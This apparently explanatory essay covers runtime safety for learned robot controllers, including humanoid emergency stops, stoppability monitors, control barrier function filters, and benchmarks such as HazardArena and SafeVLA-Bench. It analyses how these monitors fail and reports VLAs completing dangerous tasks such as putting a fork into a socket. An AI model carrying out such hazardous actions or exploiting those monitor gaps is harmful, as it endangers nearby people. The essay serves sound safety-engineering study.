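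The safety system has three parts. The detection part is the light curtain or an emergency button, which sends a signal. The evaluation part is a safety-rated controller, which issues a stop command and prevents the robot from restarting until somebody resets the system by hand. The reaction part is a program on the robot's computer, which receives the command by radio and commands the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

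The researchers compared this system with the Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop:

| Part | Reference design | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Equivalent for the humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency button | 0.9 | Can be calculated |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 | Can be calculated |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 | Unknown |
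| Total | | 7.35 | Unknown |

Engineers can calculate the contactors' share from how many switching cycles a contactor survives, how often the machine switches it and what fraction of its failures are dangerous. Balancing software fails because of a fault or a situation it can't handle, rather than wear, and nobody has established how often that happens on the G1. The robot's computer is also ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete system, and a better light curtain would not allow them to claim one.

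They cautiously compare the robot's halt to a Category 1 stop, but it is arguably closer to Category 2 because the robot needs power to remain standing.

### How long the stop takes

The time from a person crossing the light curtain to the robot standing still has six parts:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| The controller's input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
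| The controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The command travels by radio | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The longest times add up to 1,120 ms, and the paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at the standard 1.6 metres per second covers

$$1.6 \times 1.1 = 1.76 \text{ metres}$$

in that time. This is already more than the shorter side of the cell, before any allowance for an outstretched arm or for the robot walking toward the person.

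The worst case also seems too low. The 39 ms for the radio link is a measured delay, but the system can go up to 192 ms without a signal before it treats the connection as lost. Using this timeout instead of the measured delay gives a total of about 1.27 seconds, in which the person covers just over 2 metres. Established methods can rate only the first four steps, which take at most 100 ms when the radio works normally. Nearly all the rest is the time the robot takes to stop.

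Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the connection fails. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, disconnected its cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They consider this consistent with their timing budget, but the longest trial exceeded both their worst case and the corrected figure of 1.27 seconds. At walking speed, 1.3 seconds corresponds to 2.08 metres.

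Twelve trials are also too few to estimate reliably how often the robot would fall. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through twelve without a fall. The paper leaves several measurements for a later study: how often the system stops for no reason, how many lost radio messages it can tolerate, and the robot's stopping distance at different speeds. The stopping distance is the most important omission, because engineers need it to decide where to put the light curtain.

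### Stopping in mid-step

The G1's stopping time varies partly because a stop command can arrive at any point in a step. The robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly when both feet are on the floor, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still.

A simplified model gives that place. It treats the robot as a single mass at height $h$ above the floor, moving forward at speed $v$. To come to rest, the robot has to place its foot ahead of the mass by

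$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call this spot the capture point. For a mass 0.7 metres above the floor, moving at 1 metre per second, $d$ is 27 cm. If the robot's toes are only 10 cm ahead of the mass, it has to take another step. It could stop without one only below about 0.37 metres per second. The safety distance therefore has to be based on a command that arrives at the worst moment of the step.

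A shorter stop is usually safer for a wheeled robot, as long as the robot doesn't tip over or drop its load, but a humanoid that brakes too abruptly topples over its feet because its upper body keeps moving. Good grip can make this worse. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated stops on floors with different amounts of friction. With high friction, the feet could no longer slip slightly to absorb some of the motion, and hard braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet. A warehouse that replaced a smooth floor with a non-slip one to protect its workers would have to test its humanoids again.

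### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Since some stops will fail, the robot could check continuously whether it is still able to stop. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They define the quantity it estimates as

$$V(x) = P(\text{the robot reaches a stable stance without a fall or collision} \mid \text{it starts to stop in state } x)$$

where the state $x$ includes the positions and speeds of the joints. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the robot stops early, before it gets into a state from which it can't stop safely.

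To train the monitor, the researchers recorded a real G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and released it. They then recreated recorded moments in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. Most moments were easy and added little to the monitor's training, so the researchers collected more data where it had made mistakes. Trained on about 7,300 simulated stops, the monitor recognised 88% of the unsafe states, compared with 78% for a monitor trained on about as many evenly spaced moments.

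The monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones in recordings of the real robot that were not used in training, so it missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in three out of ten safe ones. Most of the unsafe states in this task did not involve balance. The stopping software moved the arms to a fixed position without accounting for the surroundings, so the arms could hit something while the legs stood still. The results are useful for this task but provide little evidence of how well the monitor predicts falls.

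With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognised more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation. Sun and colleagues conclude that this satisfies SIL 2, a grade from a parallel safety standard that roughly corresponds to PL d. That conclusion doesn't follow, because SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for a safety function in constant use, and a percentage of correctly classified states is not a failure rate per hour. Three of the paper's authors also wrote the Siemens study, which more cautiously says that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't by itself support certification.

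In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained separate stopping software and two estimators, one for the probability of a successful stop and one for how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts to stop only if both estimates have been acceptable for five control steps in a row, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints go into a damped mode and it collapses.

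In simulation, the stopping software succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 attempts that started from unfamiliar movements, but it became much less reliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, similar to those used in training, 797 would have ended in a fall. The estimators wrongly approved only 31 of these, or 3.89%, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. The robot would have fallen 2,288 times with the estimators, compared with 797 times without them. Most of those 2,288 falls would be damped collapses, which may be gentler on the robot, but nearly three times as many falls is little or no improvement for someone standing next to it.

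The researchers also ran 150 trials on a real G1. In the hardest of five movements, 28 of 30 stops failed, as the estimator had predicted. In the easiest, 3 of 30 failed, although simulated stops at that difficulty almost always succeeded. These counts are approximate because the team didn't record the robot's posture and instead inferred the falls from the estimators' own output. Long and colleagues also point out that a robot that can't stop now may be able to a moment later if it keeps moving. Their method doesn't consider waiting, so it would make the robot collapse.

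### Controlled falling

If a fall is unavoidable, software can still influence how the robot lands. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall. Switching off all joint torque, as happens when someone cuts the power, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

*SafeFall* (2025) combines a fall predictor with a second program that takes over once a fall is unavoidable, to spread the impact and protect the robot's fragile parts. According to Long and colleagues, the predictor gives more than 0.4 seconds' warning. A person can walk about 0.64 metres in 0.4 seconds, which may not be enough to get clear of a falling robot.

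Research on how humanoid robots fall mainly aims to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that people instinctively protect the head and may sacrifice an arm, whereas a robot's owner doesn't want any part to break. Training a program to protect the robot doesn't teach it to fall away from a bystander. Landing on a person might even damage the robot less, since a person is softer than concrete. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) lists falls onto people as the most frequent of twelve accident types, with 18 of 126 recorded events.

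Padding has a similar limitation. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a padded humanoid survived more than thirty falls without visible damage, while an unprotected one broke after one or two. The padding reduced the area of the robot under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. But 10 megapascals (1,000 N per square centimetre) is over two and a half times the limit for a brief contact with the back of the hand. The padding probably helps, but these pressures come from falls onto the ground, so the experiment doesn't establish that padding makes a fall onto a person acceptable.

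### Sitting down, losing weight and using wheels

A humanoid can also move into a posture that it can hold without power. Agility says that Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, can work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When someone approaches, a separate safety controller can make the robot move around them, stop or sit down, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that the robot can switch off its motors as it sits.

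Sitting is a promising solution because a robot that is stable when seated no longer needs its balancing software. It still needs that software on the way down, so an assessor would have to know how long sitting down takes and how often it fails. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, describes the robot's main computer as part of a safety file that the company is still building. Customers will get early access in the first half of 2027.

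A lighter body makes any fall less dangerous. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

$$129 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 1{,}010 \text{ joules}$$

The warehouse robot with its box carries about 150 joules of kinetic energy at top speed. A falling 35 kg humanoid releases about 170 joules if its centre of mass drops by half a metre. Not all of this energy would go into a person underneath, but a small humanoid isn't harmless just because it is light.

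Keeping people out of the robot's area is the most dependable protection available now. Agility writes that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The barrier has to allow for the robot's height, since a Digit 5 that topples at the edge of its area can land almost 2 metres outside. A light curtain can't stop a falling robot, so where there is no solid barrier, the robot needs to stay at least that far from the edge.

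A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of the problem. The base must be stable without active control, which excludes robots that balance on two wheels. Legs are worth considering where a robot has to climb stairs or step over obstacles. The warehouse has level floors, and a wheeled robot with a long enough arm can reach the same shelves, so legs would add a risk of falls for very little benefit to the firm.

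## Checking a learned controller while it runs

The warehouse robot can stop safely at almost any moment, but if it stops whenever the VLA outputs a slightly excessive speed, it will spend much of its day standing in the aisles. Engineers would often rather correct the output and let the robot continue. Some dangers also won't trigger a distance sensor, such as a box that the robot is about to set down in front of a fire exit.

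### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have a standard design, the Simplex architecture, for machines whose main controller is too complicated to verify. That controller runs the machine during normal operation. When necessary, a switch transfers control to a much simpler, verified controller that can bring the machine to a safe state.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. The warehouse robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from top speed, so if the switch waits until a person is 1 metre away, the robot can no longer stop in time. The switch has to check whether the robot could still stop after carrying out one more command from the VLA. If each command lasts 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 15 cm in that time, so the switch must act when the person is 1.35 metres away.

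*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a system of this kind built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate program stops it when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that the separate program follows this rule. They also verified the program's connection to the navigation software and tested the whole robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

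The proof covers the decision to stop, but not the braking itself. A robot with the warehouse robot's brakes and reaction time could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at about 0.18 metres per second or less. Benjumea and colleagues also leave the sensor processing unverified, and in their simulation the stopping program uses the same laser scan as the navigation software, so an obstacle missing from that scan is missing for both. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives a similar example, in which a pallet blocks the one camera that both the model and its safety layer rely on.

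### Control barrier functions

A safety filter makes smaller corrections than a Simplex switch. It checks each action the VLA proposes and changes it only as far as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that measures how far the robot is from danger. Here $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. Engineers choose $h$ so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is then

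$$\mathcal{C} = \{x \mid h(x) \ge 0\}$$

To keep the robot inside this set, the filter allows only actions $u$ that satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general version allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, then

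$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Many actions may satisfy the inequality. The filter picks the one closest to the VLA's proposal by solving a small optimisation problem many times a second:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the proposal is already safe, the solution is the proposal itself.

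Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight toward a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 metres away. With $D$ for the distance and $v$ for the robot's speed, $h = D - 0.5$ and $\dot h = -v$. The inequality becomes a speed limit, and the optimisation reduces to choosing the smaller of two numbers:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \min\big(v_{\text{VLA}},\; \alpha\,(D - 0.5)\big)$$

The brakes determine how large $\alpha$ may be. While the limit is in force, the robot has to slow down at a rate of $\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ per second and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, this is 1.2 metres per second squared, just under the brakes' maximum of 1.25. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would require harder braking than the robot can deliver, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

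| Distance to the person | Speed limit | VLA proposes | Robot drives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.20 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.40 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.5 m/s | 0 |

If a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the limit becomes $0.8\,(D - 0.5) - 1.6$, which reaches zero at 2.5 metres. Any closer, the robot must reverse to satisfy the inequality, and it can't if another robot is standing behind it. The engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does then. In the warehouse, it should stop, since a person who walks into a stationary robot is in much less danger than one hit by a moving robot.

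### When the position is late or wrong

The guarantee assumes that the filter has the true distance to the person. Suppose the program that locates people freezes for one second when the person is 2.4 metres from the robot. The filter still solves its optimisation problem correctly, but it uses the old distance and so permits the full 1.5 metres per second. After that second, the robot is 0.9 metres from the person and still at top speed, when the limit should be 0.32 metres per second. When a new measurement arrives, the robot takes another 0.2 seconds to react, brakes over the last 0.6 metres and hits the person at about 0.87 metres per second.

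A wrong distance estimate causes a similar problem. If the distance the filter uses is always 1 metre too long, the filter still permits a speed of 0.4 metres per second at contact, more than twice the 0.15 metres per second that the contact limits allow for the base.

Engineers can restore the guarantee if they can put a bound on both problems. Let $\hat D$ be the measured distance, $e$ the largest possible error and $\delta$ the greatest age of a measurement. The robot and a walking person approach each other at up to 3.1 metres per second, so a cautious version is

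$$h = \hat D - 0.5 - e - 3.1\,\delta$$

If a measurement can be off by up to 10 cm and up to 0.1 seconds old, the robot has to keep an extra 0.41 metres away. It must also stop if a measurement is older than $\delta$. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends such explicit limits on the age of data and the lifetime of commands, and warns that average delays are not enough to set them. But no margin protects a person the camera does not detect, so the warehouse robot keeps its laser scanner and separate safety controller even if it also has a filter.

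### A safety layer on a VLA

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a control barrier function to an existing VLA without retraining it. The added layer, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify, from the instruction and a camera image, the single object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector then locates that object, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space. AEGIS fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points and another around the robot's gripper, and $h$ measures the gap between the two. The optimisation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

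The researchers tested AEGIS on a simulated robot arm in 16 tasks. Each task had one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle directly in the way. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 trials.

| | Trials without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves without turning, VLA alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Gripper moves without turning, with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
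| Gripper moves and turns, VLA alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Gripper moves and turns, with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The layer also helped the robot finish more tasks, partly because the VLA alone often knocked obstacles over and then could not reach its target. In the longest tasks, however, adding the layer lowered completion from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could turn. A side effect that Hu and colleagues observed elsewhere in their tests may explain the drop. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA then behaved erratically.

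AEGIS has a mathematical proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31% of trials in the fuller test. The proof assumes that the layer picks the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. But sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector misplaced the obstacle. AEGIS does not protect the rest of the arm, which may also have hit things.

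These results don't show that the layer would protect people. The obstacles were household objects that did not move by themselves, and the researchers leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements. If a worker were reaching into a shelf, the discarded points could include her hand. The team also ran the layer on a real robot arm, but showed the results only in a video.

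### Training caution into the model

SafeVLA, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, changes the model itself. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, describe how this kind of training works. At each step $t$, the robot earns a reward $r_t$ for progress and incurs a cost $c_t$ for breaking a safety rule. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the training looks for the policy that solves

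$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $d$ is a budget for safety costs. In practice the algorithm maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ as long as the average cost is over budget. SafeVLA's test tasks include navigating indoors and fetching objects, and the dangers include blind corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

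The method's main weakness is that it limits only an average, written $\mathbb{E}$. A budget of 0.1 per task allows a violation scored 1 in every tenth task, but also one scored 100, which could be a crushed hand, in every thousandth task.

Tayal and Nambi try to fix this by training a second network to estimate the worst moment ahead. Again without the discount, it estimates

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_t \ell(s_t)$$

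Here $\ell$ is a safety margin that turns negative when the robot breaks a rule. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from state $s$ onward if it acts as carefully as it can. Training rewards only progress in states where the network's estimate of $V$ is well above zero, and only a return to safety in all other states. The margins come from a vision-language model that scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

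In the developers' own comparison on five sets of tasks, the new method's total safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. This is a large improvement, but 43% of SafeVLA's safety cost remains. The finished model also runs without any filter, so its safety depends entirely on what it learned. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the model inside a learned video simulation that predicts the safety costs of each action. This avoids real accidents during training, but the model can learn to avoid only the dangers that the simulation predicts.

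### Outside limits and learned preferences

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes safety preferences, which rank possible actions by risk, from constraints, which rule actions out. Training mostly produces preferences. A cautious VLA will usually slow down near a worker, but nobody can state a speed it will never exceed. A filter enforces a speed limit. An assessor can examine the filter separately and keep relying on it when the VLA changes, provided the sensors and brakes stay the same.

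External limits work only for quantities that people can define and sensors can measure. A learned preference can cover vaguer things, such as giving more room to someone who looks unsteady. It can also steer the robot away from hazards earlier, so the filter has to intervene less.

Training and the filter work well together. Suppose the VLAs in the warehouse fleet propose a dangerous movement near a person 1,000 times a year, and the filter misses one in 1,000. One dangerous movement a year then gets through. If better training reduces the proposals by 57%, the figure falls to 0.43, assuming the remaining proposals are no harder for the filter to catch. If they mostly occur in dark corners where the filter's camera also fails, the training has removed the cases that the filter would have caught anyway. The engineers should therefore base the guarantee in the safety case on the filter or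 the safety controller, and use training to reduce how often it has to intervene.

### Permission to start

A filter checks one movement at a time, but the robot can also reject a whole task before it moves. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this runtime admission. The answer may be to allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For the warehouse robot, the checks could look like this:

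| Check | Condition | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The order is to carry closed boxes | Refuse an order to fetch a cutter |
| Tool and load | Standard gripper, box of up to 15 kg | Refuse an 18 kg box |
| Place | The aisle is dry and lit, with no cleaner in it | Take another route or wait |
| Health | Scanner and brakes work; the battery can power the task and a safe return | Charge or call a mechanic |
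| Supervision | A supervisor who can stop the robot is on duty | Wait |
| Evidence | The software version is the one in the assurance case | Refuse all tasks |

None of these checks requires the VLA to judge its own abilities, and ordinary software can carry out most of them. The task check is harder if workers give spoken orders, because a program has to interpret them. The firm can avoid this by having workers choose from a fixed list of jobs, but this gives up part of what makes a VLA attractive.

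Conditions can change after the robot sets off. For example, a bottle may break in the aisle or the lights may fail, so the robot has to keep monitoring the assumptions behind its permission. For each assumption, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to specify a signal, how often the robot checks it, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and who resolves the problem. For a wet floor, the signal might be the difference between how fast the wheels turn and how fast the robot moves. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the robot slows down within half a second and the supervisor inspects the floor. Stanford Law School lists other responses, including asking a person for help and switching to a simpler controller.

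Gradual changes are easier to miss. If the filter corrected the VLA three times an hour during the trial and now does so twelve times an hour, something has changed, even if every correction worked. A worn gripper or a new kind of shiny packaging could be the cause.

Some developers also train a detector to recognise scenes unlike those in the training data, but false alarms limit its usefulness. Suppose one minute in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those minutes but also 5% of the ordinary ones. Each robot then raises about three false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 50 is justified. A supervisor with 100 robots would soon stop checking the alarms. Such a detector is more useful if it makes the robot slow down automatically, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay.

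### Hazards of meaning

Putting a power bank on a tray is harmless, but putting it on a hot stove can start a fire, even though the robot arm makes almost the same movement in both cases. A control barrier function that measures the distance between gripper and obstacle also gives the same result for both, so it misses the danger, which comes from what the objects are and what the request means.

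*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs can tell such cases apart, using pairs of scenes that require the same movement, one harmless and one dangerous. In simpler tests, a clumsy robot looks safe because it lacks the skill to complete any task, including a harmful one. With paired scenes, if a robot can complete the harmless task, its failure to refuse the dangerous one can't be explained by a lack of skill.

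The full collection has 51 dangerous scenarios in seven categories, including fire, electricity, chemicals and loss of property. For the main test, the researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks, then gave them the dangerous counterparts of those tasks as well. They also recorded whether a robot reached the point just before harm, such as holding a fork at the opening of a socket, because a robot that gets that far and then drops the fork has not refused the task.

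All four models became better at the dangerous tasks as they became better at the harmless ones. The strongest, π0, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and in 61% of the dangerous trials it at least reached the point just before harm. On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction, it averaged 46.0% on the harmless tasks and 39.6% on the dangerous ones. When a soft mannequin stood in for a baby, the robot completed 89% of the harmless hand-overs and 82% of the dangerous ones.

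This is roughly what behaviour cloning should produce, since none of the demonstrations showed a refusal. Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches, then returns to its resting position without doing harm.

| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Dangerous trials that reached the point just before harm |
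|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Harmless tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Harmless tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

With this simple change, completed dangerous tasks on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. However, the refusals came from the same scenario templates as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how a robot would handle a danger the templates didn't cover. Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs that looked and sounded nearly alike, which suggests the models had partly learned to recognise particular scenes.

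The other remedy was a judge, a separate vision-language model with 32 billion parameters that receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action. If it classifies the action as dangerous, the arm holds still. Averaged over the seven categories, the judge caught 77% of the dangerous cases and wrongly stopped 10% of the harmless ones. It caught every electrical hazard but no hazard to property, and it allowed a robot to throw valuables in the bin. In the category of physical harm to people, it caught 93% of the dangerous cases and wrongly stopped 22% of the harmless ones.

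The judge takes about 3 seconds to return a result. Li and colleagues warn that a correct safety decision can be useless if it comes too late. In 3 seconds, the warehouse robot drives 4.5 metres. A judge like this is suited to checks before a task starts or before the gripper closes on an object, but it can't replace the safety controller.

### Is robot safety guarding the wrong thing?

Some AI safety researchers think that robot engineers neglect the model's decisions. They consider keeping a robot from bumping into people a solved problem that has little to do with the model, but they think almost nothing checks whether an action was right in its context. Some of the relevant facts are not visible. A robot that moves a pallet blocking a doorway may be tidying up, or it may be removing a barrier that a mechanic put there to keep people away from an open lift shaft.

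The HazardArena results support the complaint about decisions. But contact remains unsolved for robots that rely on learned perception, as the collisions with AEGIS show, and it is far from solved for humanoids. Contact limits also reduce the harm from bad decisions. If the VLA wrongly decides to push past a worker, an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second would do much less harm than one moving at 1.5.

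Engineers can also guard against some hazards of meaning by limiting where a robot acts or what it carries, and simple software can check those limits. The warehouse firm can mark every fire exit on the robots' map as an area where they may not put anything down, so the robots don't need to understand what a fire exit is for. Its rule about closed boxes already keeps loose blades out of the gripper in the same way. This works because the firm knows its building and needs only one kind of job done. The criticism is much stronger for household robots, because people buy them to deal with whatever is lying around.

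## What tests and field data can prove

Suppose the warehouse robot brings a box to the right shelf but knocks over a stepladder on the way. A test that records only whether the box arrived counts this as a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* instead divides trials into four outcomes:

| | No limit broken | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success: the box arrives and nothing else happens | Unsafe success: the box arrives, but the ladder falls |
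| Task not completed | Safe failure: the robot stops and waits for help | Unsafe failure: the robot drops the box on someone's foot |

The survey's main measure is the safe-success rate:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{trials with the task completed and no unacceptable violation}}{\text{all trials}}$$

Testers should report the safe-success rate with the other three numbers, because a robot that scores 80% might spend the other 20% of its trials waiting harmlessly or knocking over ladders. Safe failures include both necessary stops, such as for a cleaner, and unnecessary ones, such as for a shadow. The rate also counts a scratched carton the same as a person's broken arm, so testers should report how severe the violations were and what the worst one was.

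When a robot should refuse an order, completing the task counts as a failure, so testers measure how often it refuses. Li and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated tasks, in which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks.

### Unsafe successes in SafeVLA-Bench

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety scores to two simulated tests that VLA developers already use, without changing the tasks. In LIBERO, a robot arm moves objects on a tabletop, and in RoboCasa-365, a mobile robot works in a kitchen. The paper tests 18 models on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365.

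They recorded forces, positions and angles throughout each run and checked them against up to eight rules. For example, no contact force may exceed 200 N, an object that isn't part of the task may not move more than 5 mm, and a carried object may not tilt more than 15 degrees. A rule doesn't apply if the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a wine bottle to slide it into a rack.

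The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that a measurement has to meet over time. For a rule that a measured value $x(t)$ must always stay below a limit $c$, the logic gives a margin:

$$\rho = \min_t \big(c - x(t)\big)$$

With a contact force limit of 200 N, a run that peaks at 201 N has a margin of −1 N, and one that peaks at 500 N has a margin of −300 N. A negative margin on any rule makes the run unsafe. A separate severity score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at a higher value, which is 400 N for contact forces. The two runs score 0.005 and 1.

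Fifteen of the LIBERO models completed more than 90% of their tasks, but they broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs broke a rule. The published rates are enough to work out all four outcomes, here for two models from each test:

| Model | Test | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 80.6% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
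| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| π0 | Kitchen | 20.1% | 12.3% | 24.0% | 43.6% |

π0 had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchen, but only because it rarely succeeded. It broke a rule in more than half of its runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks of the nine models and came sixth for safety. In the group of five kitchen models that started from the same scenes, the completion rate ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. A buyer who chose among these five by completion rate would get more work done but hardly any more safety.

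Some of the violations may be due to the task or the rule. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task is nearly impossible without hard contact or the models share a flaw.

The scores can also improve a model. The researchers took 1,600 runs by a model called π0.5 and formed 607 pairs. Both runs in each pair began in the same scene and completed the task, but only one did so safely. They trained the model to prefer the safe run. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three rounds of training, while task completion fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test runs started from new positions but used the same ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety gain carries over to other tasks.

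Li and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so a score above 90% can reflect memorisation. A model that breaks rules in scenes it has practically memorised is unlikely to break fewer in new ones.

None of the simulated scenes contains a person, so the results can't show how often these models would hurt somebody. The limits are also proxies. Fan and colleagues base the 200 N limit on ISO's contact rules, but those rules allow only 140 N on a clamped hand. A robot that pressed a hand against a shelf with 190 N would pass the benchmark but exceed the ISO limit.

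The percentages depend heavily on where the limits lie:

| Force limit | Successful tabletop runs that break a rule | Successful kitchen runs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37% | 71% |
| 200 N | 20% | 46% |
| 500 N | 11% | 26% |

The shares fall to 2% and 19% if the force limit is 500 N, the tilt and torque limits are roughly doubled, and the limit on moving other objects rises tenfold to 50 mm. The ranking of the models changes less under moderate adjustments, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how dangerous any of them is. The simulated forces are also imprecise because the simulator calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts. A typical force violation on the tabletop is short, lasting a single control step of 0.05 seconds.

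A small trial on a real robot arm confirmed that unsafe successes happen outside simulation. The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts to put groceries in a box, but in four of these successes the item slipped or fell early and still ended up in the box. The arm had no force sensors, and one of the researchers judged the runs from video against only two of the eight rules, so four out of 26 is a very rough estimate.

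### How much a harmless period proves

Rule violations are common enough to count in a few hundred runs. Serious injuries should be so rare that the warehouse firm sees none for a long time, and the firm needs to know how much a record without serious injuries proves.

Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per robot-hour. The probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a harmless period of this length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

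$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

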